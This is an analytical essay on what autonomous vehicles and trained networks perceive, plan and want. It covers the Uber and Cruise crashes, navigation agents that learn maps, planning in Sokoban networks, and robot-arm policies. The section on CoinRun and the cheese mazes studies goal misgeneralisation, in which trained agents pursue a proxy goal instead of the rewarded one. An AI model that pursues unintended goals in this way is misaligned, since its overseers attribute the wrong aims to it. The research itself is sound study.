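Headlines differed on what the car had perceived. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings. About a year and a half later, WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) covered a fuller account. A reader of the second headline might easily say that the car did not see the pedestrian.

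The sensors detected her in good time, and the software tracked something at her position until the crash, so "The car saw her and did not stop" is partly right. But it also suggests that the car registered a person walking into its path and carried on. For more than four seconds, the software instead classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and predicted that she would stand still or keep to another lane.

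The car's software detected Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian. It planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact and registered an emergency at 1.2 seconds, and it would have had no reason to do either if it had not detected her. Saying "the car did not see her" is accurate about the failure to classify her as a pedestrian, and it correctly implies that something went wrong before the question of braking arose, but it is wrong if it means that she went undetected.

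The first description fits the last 1.2 seconds fairly well if "her" is changed to "a bicycle". The software then represented, roughly correctly, that a bicycle was in the car's lane and a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. The designers had delayed braking because they distrusted the software's alarms and expected the operator to deal with emergencies. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the car was indifferent to hitting the bicycle.

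### Why an observer would have expected the car to brake

Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs implies that, after a second or two of readings, the car ought to have believed that something was moving across the road towards its lane. An observer who credited the car with this belief and a desire not to hit anything would have expected it to brake several seconds before impact.

Observers who make this prediction assume, almost without noticing, that the car keeps treating a detected object as the same object. A human driver who first takes a shape for a parked car and then for a cyclist does not forget that it has been moving. When Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path.

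Dennett noticed that when such a prediction fails, people tend to revise the belief they attributed to the system but still assume the system is rational. "It didn't see her" is a revision of this kind. The timeline shows that it is also wrong, because the system had the relevant readings and the software used them in a way that no sensible driver would.

Someone who took the design stance and knew the rules for classes, goals and history could have done better. Given the sequence of classes in the table, they could have predicted that the car would not brake in time. But they could not have worked out the sequence from the rules alone, because it depended on how the software would classify a person pushing a bicycle at night.

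A good track record would not have revealed the problem either. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so an observer could have predicted their behavior correctly many times without testing the prediction that failed in the crash. The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to "automation complacency", in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works.

An observer judging by the car's behaviour could also have made the opposite mistake. The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph over the last few seconds for a right turn at the next junction, but a bystander could easily have thought it was reacting to Herzberg.

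Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The company told the NTSB that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because the test changed the software but kept the input the same, it is better evidence about the cause than watching more cars would be. But Uber changed several things in the software, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

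### Detecting something and perceiving it

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge sharply distinguished perceiving from merely sensing. A sensor registers what reaches its surface. Burge ties perception to perceptual constancies, which are abilities to represent a thing, or one of its properties, as the same even when the stimulation from it changes a great deal. For example, people see a plate as round even when its angle produces an oval image in the eye. Burge is confident that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. In *Perception*, he also distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information theory describes.

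Constancy matters because the same light reaching the eye could have come from many different scenes. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. A perceptual system has to turn this ambiguous input into a definite representation of the world, which can be accurate or mistaken. Burge thinks that talk of accuracy doesn't help explain simpler sensing, such as an amoeba's sensitivity to light.

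He also distinguishes two elements in a perceptual state. One picks out a particular thing, and the other attributes a property or kind to it. Someone who says "That's a bird. No, it's a kite" is still picking out the same thing but now attributes a different kind to it.

Uber's tracker passes part of Burge's test. The car was travelling at 20 metres a second, so its distance from everything nearby was constantly changing, yet the software could represent an object as standing still on the road. The software also linked successive readings to one moving object while that object's class stayed the same. When the class changed, the software stopped using this link to predict the object's path, so its predictions in effect treated the vehicle at 2.7 seconds before impact and the bicycle at 2.6 as two different things. The NTSB found that the software tracked Herzberg until the crash, so some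 part of it still connected the two, but the part that predicted her path did not use that connection.

On Burge's account, the missing label "pedestrian" matters less than the headlines suggest. He thinks perceptual systems themselves represent only a fairly small range of attributes, such as shape and colour, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further abilities. A driver who mistook Herzberg for a cyclist but kept track of one body moving across the road would still have perceived her, and would probably have braked.

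Burge reads Dretske and Millikan as requiring less for perception, because they base content on function. If a designer's purpose can supply the function, reliable detection that guides action is enough. By this standard, the car perceived an obstacle 1.5 seconds before impact, when detecting it produced a plan to steer around it. The car arguably perceived an obstacle from the start, because the planner took account of every object the sensors detected.

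Burge objects that this confuses being accurate with being useful. An animal's predator detector may be wrong most of the time but still help the animal survive if the false alarms keep it strong and agile. The opposite happened in Tempe, where the software's state at 1.2 seconds before impact was about as accurate as it ever became but did nothing to prevent the crash. A cruder system that braked for every suspicious reading would have been wrong more often but might have saved Herzberg's life. Defenders of the functional view can reply that the state still had the function of guiding the brakes, and that another part of the design stopped it from doing so.

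This reply is reasonable, and the crash doesn't settle whether the car perceived anything. Burge developed his criterion for animals, and his critics doubt that it separates perception from sensation even in them. But it is the more useful of the two views for understanding what went wrong in Tempe, because it depends on whether the software treated a series of readings as coming from one thing. It doesn't explain the whole failure, because the software still predicted the wrong path during the second when the class stayed at "bicycle" and the tracker had the constancy it needed.

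### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis of the causes, written by the engineering firm Exponent, in a filing with a California regulator.

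Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarised Exponent as finding that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. That was true until the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that collision, the tracking became intermittent, and the taxi last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it reached her. It then braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

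Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" problem and says that the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten her. He also notes that earlier, almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that the two might collide. A person who predicted both paths would usually conclude that they might.

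The taxi dragged the woman because its software had the wrong location for her. Just before impact, the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the taxi. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after hitting a person head-on, but to pull over after a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The taxi began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. The software had also stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent's analysis this made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian.

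An observer would have expected the taxi to stay where it was, and Exponent agreed that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. One of the taxi's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so it did not connect them to the person the taxi had just hit. A passer-by might have thought the taxi stopped because it had noticed her, but it stopped because her body was holding back a wheel and the software registered a mismatch in the wheel speeds.

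Uber had stopped suppressing emergency braking by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. Neither Uber's programme nor Cruise's survives in 2026, since Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Uber's car used fixed rules to assign a goal to a bicycle, while Cruise's taxi already used a trained network to predict paths. Some developers, including Tesla and Wayve, have since trained single networks that turn camera images into driving commands. Such a network may track a pedestrian very well without containing a labelled entry for her. After a crash, investigators might first have to find out whether and where the network stored her position.

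## Simulated navigators that learned a map without being given one

Simulated agents are well suited to studying what a trained network stores, because researchers can read and change every number in the network and repeat a trial as often as they like. Two especially well-documented cases are a network that finds its way through unfamiliar houses and another that solves box-pushing puzzles. An observer would naturally credit the first with a map and the second with a planner, though nobody built either one in.

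### Crossing a house without sight or touch

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent rewarded only for reaching places would learn to make a map. Their simulated agent moves through 3D copies of real houses. At each step, its network receives the coordinates of the goal and the agent's own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It has no camera, range-finder or bump sensor. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

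The network is an LSTM, a standard type that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. These 3,072 numbers are its only memory, which is empty at the start of each trial. Nothing in the design connects any number with a place, whereas in an engineered occupancy grid, programmers decide in advance which number stands for which patch of floor. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. It was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and stopping there.

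In houses it had never entered before, the trained agent reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of trials, with a path efficiency of 62.9 per cent. The efficiency of one trial is

*S* × *d* / max(*l*, *d*),

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *d* is the length of the shortest possible path and *l* is the length of the path taken. An agent that travels 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.625.

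The agent spends most of its time near walls. To test whether it only follows them, Wijmans and colleagues compared it with a "bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They even gave the algorithm an oracle that indicated whether to turn left or right at each wall. The algorithm always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46 per cent.

The researchers also limited the trained agent's memory by rebuilding it from only the most recent steps. With just the latest step, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agent therefore depends on information from much earlier in the trial. That information need not be a map, since a record that one wall had led to a dead end would also help.

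### Collisions, shortcuts and floor plans

The agent can't feel a collision, but its network could infer one when the agent tries to move forward and its position hardly changes. To check whether the network's memory contains information about collisions, Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Their probe multiplied each number in the memory by a fixed weight and used the total to determine whether the agent had collided. It was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was enough to be right 96 per cent of the time.

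A probe this simple can't compute much itself, so the information must be present in an accessible form. The comparison with guessing doesn't show how much of this information an untrained network would also carry. The result also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To test that, someone would have to set those ten numbers to their "collision" values while the agent is in open space and see whether it behaves as if it had hit a wall.

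The next experiment imitated one by Emil Menzel, who in 1973 had a person carry a chimpanzee around and show it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route. In the simulated version, one agent travelled from a start to a goal. The researchers copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design, which they had trained separately to use such memories. They then gave the second agent the same start and goal, and its efficiency was 85.0 per cent.

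The memory contributed less than the rise from 62.9 to 85.0 per cent suggests. Second agents given an empty memory still scored about 72 per cent, partly because the researchers had to leave out trials in which the first agent never arrived. That exclusion alone would raise 62.9 per cent to about 66. The transplanted memory therefore added about 13 percentage points. In another control, the researchers moved an untrained network, with random settings, along the same path and transplanted its memory. This memory was no more useful than an empty one, which rules out the possibility that any network fed those positions would form a useful memory.

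The second agents did equally well when travelling from the goal back to the start. A recording of the first agent's turns could not explain this, and an agent following one would have repeated the first agent's detours. In a sample of 216 trials, 62 per cent of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop, and the loops averaged about 8 metres. The second agents tended to skip these loops.

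It is less clear that the memory holds a map of places the first agent never visited. In trials where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on return trips. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unexplored space. These averages include stretches where the two paths coincide, but they are still small for a house. They would also fit a memory that stored a simplified version of the first agent's route, if the second agent cut the corners when following it.

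Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, and it made larger errors for positions on detours. They say that this forgetting partly explains the shortcuts. They use "map" loosely, for any spatial representation that supports behaviour like taking shortcuts. The neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel required more of a "cognitive map", which has to let an animal reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is.

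The most direct evidence for a map is that a larger decoder learned to turn the agent's final memory into a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of its path. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. If the true and decoded plans each marked 100 squares as free, these scores would mean that they agreed on about 49 and 22 squares respectively.

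The untrained network is an important control because a decoder that has seen many floor plans could score some points by drawing a typical house, and could do so equally well with a useless memory. The extra 20 points must therefore come from what the trained agent stored. But the decoder still supplies part of the plan. When the agent had travelled close to one wall, the decoder commonly drew a second wall parallel to it, and there often was a corridor, though the agent may never have been near the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs general knowledge of buildings as well as the memory. A particular wall in a decoded plan is therefore not proof that the agent had stored that wall.

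An experimenter could delete Shakey's statement that a box blocked a door and predict what the robot would do next. Wijmans and colleagues do not report a comparable test, such as editing the agent's memory so that the map decoded from it shows a wall in a new place and checking whether the agent goes around it.

### Reaching the goal without a map

Agents that can see take shorter paths than blind ones, but they may not have better maps. One agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, reached an efficiency of 83 per cent after training on a larger set of houses. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from the memory of another agent with a depth camera, the results were mixed. By the overlap measure, the untrained network did slightly better than the trained one, with both scoring between 40 and 43 per cent. By a measure that gives equal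 weight to free and blocked space, the trained network did better, with 61.8 per cent against 53.1.

Without the untrained control, an overlap of 40 per cent would have looked like stronger evidence for a map than the blind agent's 32.5 per cent. The most likely explanation for the control's result is that depth images contain so much information about the surroundings that some of it survives even in a random network.

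This doesn't prove that the sighted agent had no map. It may have stored a sparser one, such as a network of connected places, and used the camera for the details. The researchers couldn't use the transplant to find out, because the sighted agent's paths were already too short for a second agent to improve on. They suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. With a camera, the task is easier because the agent can see the doorway and doesn't need to remember it.

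A blind agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from one trial to the next, learned an even simpler solution. It stopped following walls and took nearly perfect paths, with an efficiency of 99 per cent, but it failed every time in any other house. It had memorised which way to go from each position in the training house, so it did not need to work out the layout during a trial.

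These agents find their way differently. One builds up information about each new house, one has fixed routes through a single house, and the sighted one may rely mostly on what is in front of it. An observer who watched them only where they do well would describe all of them as knowing the way. The blind agent also formed its map under very favourable conditions that a delivery robot does not have. Its position sensor was perfect, its movements had no errors, and its memory never had to last longer than one trip.

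### A plan on a puzzle board

Predicting a detour also involves attributing a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

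The network is of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a component for predicting the results of its actions. It still plays as if it planned ahead, and it solves more puzzles when given a few extra steps of computation before its first move. Such behaviour could also come from a large collection of learned rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

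To look for plans, they trained probes to answer two questions about every square on the board:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square, if ever?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square, if ever?

Each of the network's three layers is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for one square. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which is 1 when a probe finds every case of a direction with no false alarms. For the four directions of box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the board. These scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Probes given a patch of nine squares on the board did a little better, at about 0.4. This control rules out the possibility that the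 second-layer probes scored well only because the pushes are obvious from nearby squares.

When the researchers drew the answers for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the move it would make in a given number of steps did only a little better than their controls. The description "It plans to push that box round the corner" is therefore closer to what the network stores than "It plans to go left twice and then up".

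In some puzzles, pushing the nearest box onto its target would block a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The network needed more computation before its first move to solve puzzles with longer corridors. It solved at least half of the puzzles with two-square corridors without any extra computation steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. This would be expected if the network has to extend a route back from the far end before it stops pushing the nearest box first.

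Other tests produced behaviour that the intentional stance would not have predicted. The network planned routes even on boards with no player to follow them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, it found another, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the longer route. Dennett's rule would credit the network with knowing about the gap, because the gap was in plain view.

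### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows affect what the network does, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. The researchers then changed its activity at particular squares:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

where *g* is the set of 32 numbers for a square and *w* is the direction in which a trained probe looks for a given answer. They added the "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added changes of similar size taken from untrained probes.

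| Layer changed | Player takes the long route: trained probe | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route: trained probe | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control shows that a disturbance of this size does not always push the network onto the long route, although random changes often succeeded about 30% of the time. The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing because random changes almost never worked there.

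The interventions also produced new routes in the decoded plans, which suggests that the network had changed its plan and was not just being forced into a move. The meaning of the edited state is less certain. The "never" direction makes the network less likely to use a square, but an observer could describe the same state as "blocked" or "not worth using", and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

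Bush and colleagues made these interventions on puzzles they designed for the purpose. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples in which it drops a bad route for a better one. They also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and, in preliminary tests, in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

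### Probes that predict without controlling

In a parallel study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on standard, harder puzzles. They trained their own network of the same type and changed its activity at about 24,000 points during play. Edits to the direction in which a box would move had the intended effect 49.3 per cent of the time. They tended to fail when the push would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when an edit was counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

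The probe for the player's own movements gave a very different result. It predicted them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.72, but editing the activity it read changed the player's move in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the more generous count. A researcher who stopped after training the probe would have believed they had found the state that guides the player.

The same study explained a habit that looks irrational. The player sometimes walks in a circle early in a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. An observer might say that it is stalling while it thinks, and several tests supported this. The decoded plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. New versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still replaced much of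 their circling with waiting. A few circles may still be accidents, but describing the player as a rational agent led to a correct prediction about the network's internal activity.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found a way to read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number for every square. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 channels that carry parts of the plan. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent.

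Editing the channels for the player's movements worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe, which had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not control it. The player's channels also matter only when it isn't pushing a box. The weak 2024 result was therefore partly due to the probe, and a failed edit is not good evidence that a state plays no role.

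In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found how the network chooses between routes. Activity spreads from square to square, obstacles send negative values back along routes that run into them, and where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The channels don't record how long a route is, but a short route usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner. An observer would therefore say that the network prefers short routes, and would usually predict its choice correctly. By exploiting the effect of timing, the researchers got the network to take the longer of two routes.

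They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more separately trained networks. This is a useful replication, although all three Sokoban studies share an author and concentrate on one type of network. The search was also easier in this type because its activity is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for each square. A robot policy that turns camera images into motor commands may have no such layout. In none of these experiments did researchers edit a map or a plan inside a physical robot's policy, so the results show what a trained network can contain and how to test for it, but not what today's robots contain.

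### How much evidence to ask for

These studies support a three-part standard. First, a probe should read the information from the system's internal activity better than it can from the input or from an untrained network. Second, erasing that activity should damage the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Third, editing the activity should change the behaviour in the way the attribution predicts. The third part is the most demanding, because erasing a state shows that it matters but shows little about what it represents.

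The plan for moving boxes in Sokoban meets all three criteria. The blind navigator's map clearly meets the first. It partly meets the second, because the agent fails without its memory and another agent can use that memory to take better paths. However, neither result isolates the floor plan from everything else in the memory. Nobody has tested the map against the third criterion. The collision signal meets only the first, and without the comparison with an untrained network.

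An interpretationist may reply that this standard is too strict, since we conclude that a friend knows the way to the station without altering her brain. On this view, the standard only tests a theory about how the system produces its behaviour. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes is real enough to predict most of its choices, although no part of the network stores it. This fits Dennett's point that a neat pattern need not have an equally neat cause.

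This is a strong reply to the question of whether the agent has a belief, but not to the question of whether it updated a map. Realists can also point out that Taufeeque and colleagues were able to make the network choose a longer route because they knew how it worked. Someone who had only watched it choose short routes would have had little reason to expect it to choose a longer one.

Interpretationists can sometimes test behaviour instead of using a probe. An experimenter can expose the blind agent's memorised routes just by moving it from the house it was trained in to a second house. For the sighted agent, the experimenter could switch off the camera halfway through a trial. If the agent still found its way back through rooms it had already crossed, without bumping along the walls, that would be better evidence of a stored map than any number of successful trips with the camera on.

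## CoinRun and robot-arm policies: goals and perception that fail when the scene changes

The simulated navigator that memorised its way round one house failed every time in any other, so its limits were easy to notice. Some trained agents fail less obviously. In a new setting they still move skilfully, but towards something other than what their training rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An observer who sees such an agent only in its training setting can attribute the wrong goal to it without making a wrong prediction.

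This happens because training rewards behaviour regardless of what produces it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, and imitation learning strengthens whatever matches the recorded demonstrations. If the rewarded object is always in the same place, a network that heads for that place gets as much reward as one that heads for the object. A training artefact is behaviour that results from such a coincidence in the data or the reward and only looks like a goal or a perception.

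### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

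In these levels, "It wants the coin" and "It goes right" predict the same moves. In the calculation that Orseau and colleagues proposed, the likelihood ratio between the two descriptions therefore stays at 1, no matter how many levels an observer watches.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. This is little evidence of a desire for coins, because a baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, as the coin is often in the agent's path. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the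 coin had been invisible, so the coin may have had some influence.

A few levels with the coin moved are enough to separate the two descriptions. Suppose that on these levels an agent that wants the coin would get it 95 per cent of the time, and one that only goes right would get it 55 per cent of the time. If the agent being tested gets six coins in ten levels, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.55)^6 × (0.05/0.45)^4, or about 0.004, which is about 250 to 1 in favour of "It goes right". Even 100,000 ordinary levels would not have separated the two descriptions.

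An observer could still keep the original description, that the agent wants the coin, by adding that it didn't see the coin. This is hard to believe in one case from the replication, where the agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The agent might also have been trying to reach the end wall rather than to keep going right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the network has a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who saw only this output would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

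The network could learn to pursue the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random positions in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

Two of Langosco's other experiments show how specific these artefacts can be. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so anyone who had said "It's looking for the line" would have been wrong about which feature mattered. In the other, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, though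 half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it already had.

Agents that fail in these ways can still have goals. Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau's test to scripted paths on a small grid. When the paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from an agent rather than a device. When the paths followed one memorised route and wandered at random elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. On this test, a misgeneralising system has a goal, but the observer is mistaken about what it is.

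### Cheese, the corner and channel 55

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right part. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five squares.

The researchers ran the agent in about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was away from the corner and the path to it split off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Describing it as wanting cheese and sometimes making mistakes would miss a pattern in its failures. The researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork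 to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path. One would not expect this of a rational agent that wanted the cheese, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected pictures of the channels and found 11 in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. As a test, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

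The researchers then set a single number in one of these channels, channel 55, to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To compare methods, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path to the target. This averaged 0.647 across the squares of small mazes when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry its position.

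This is good evidence for an inner state that registers where the cheese is and helps to steer the agent. It is weaker evidence for a desire. In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity *A* in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the agent was running:

*A*′ = *A* − (*A*_cheese − *A*_no cheese).

The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. One could say that it no longer wanted the cheese or that it no longer saw it. Mini and colleagues found that the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. If the network had one adjustable quantity for how much it wanted cheese, addition and subtraction should have had opposite effects, unless the quantity was already at its maximum.

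A similar adjustment for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there. When the researchers added this and subtracted the cheese difference at the same time, they got both effects. This is some evidence that the network has at least two partly separate tendencies, which Mini and colleagues call context-dependent goals, and that distance and layout affect which one the agent follows. An observer who saw only the 71.4 per cent figure might attribute a single goal and treat the rest as error.

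### Robot arms that reach for what used to be there

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA, a widely used example, divides each dimension of a movement into 256 intervals and predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

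Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice. A high score is therefore weak evidence of perception, although it is natural to say that the arm understood the request, saw the bottle and picked it up. Similarly, an agent's success in reaching a coin is weak evidence about its goal if the coin is always at the end of the level.

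When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup and asked for the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements and still put the salad dressing in the basket. These are individual examples, but the success rates are consistent with them. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, fell to about zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The newer π0.5 did somewhat better, succeeding 38 per cent of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

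*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage success rates of four of the models.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
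| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT's high score for reworded instructions does not necessarily mean that it understands English well. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed in the group of tasks about picking up different objects, although it dropped on longer tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in nearly every case they examined, the arm carried out the old task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup.

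The arms used their cameras rather than simply replaying recorded movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every image, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time. So an arm can use its camera to pick up the bottle without recognising the bottle.

### Why the command made so little difference

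In many training sets, the scene reveals the task, so a network can learn what to do without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports a test of this on 24 simulated tasks with a humanoid robot. A model given instructions succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time, and one trained without them succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the problem with Bayes' rule. The probability of an action *a*, given the image *o* and the instruction *l*, is

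P(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ P(*a* | *o*) × P(*l* | *a*, *o*).

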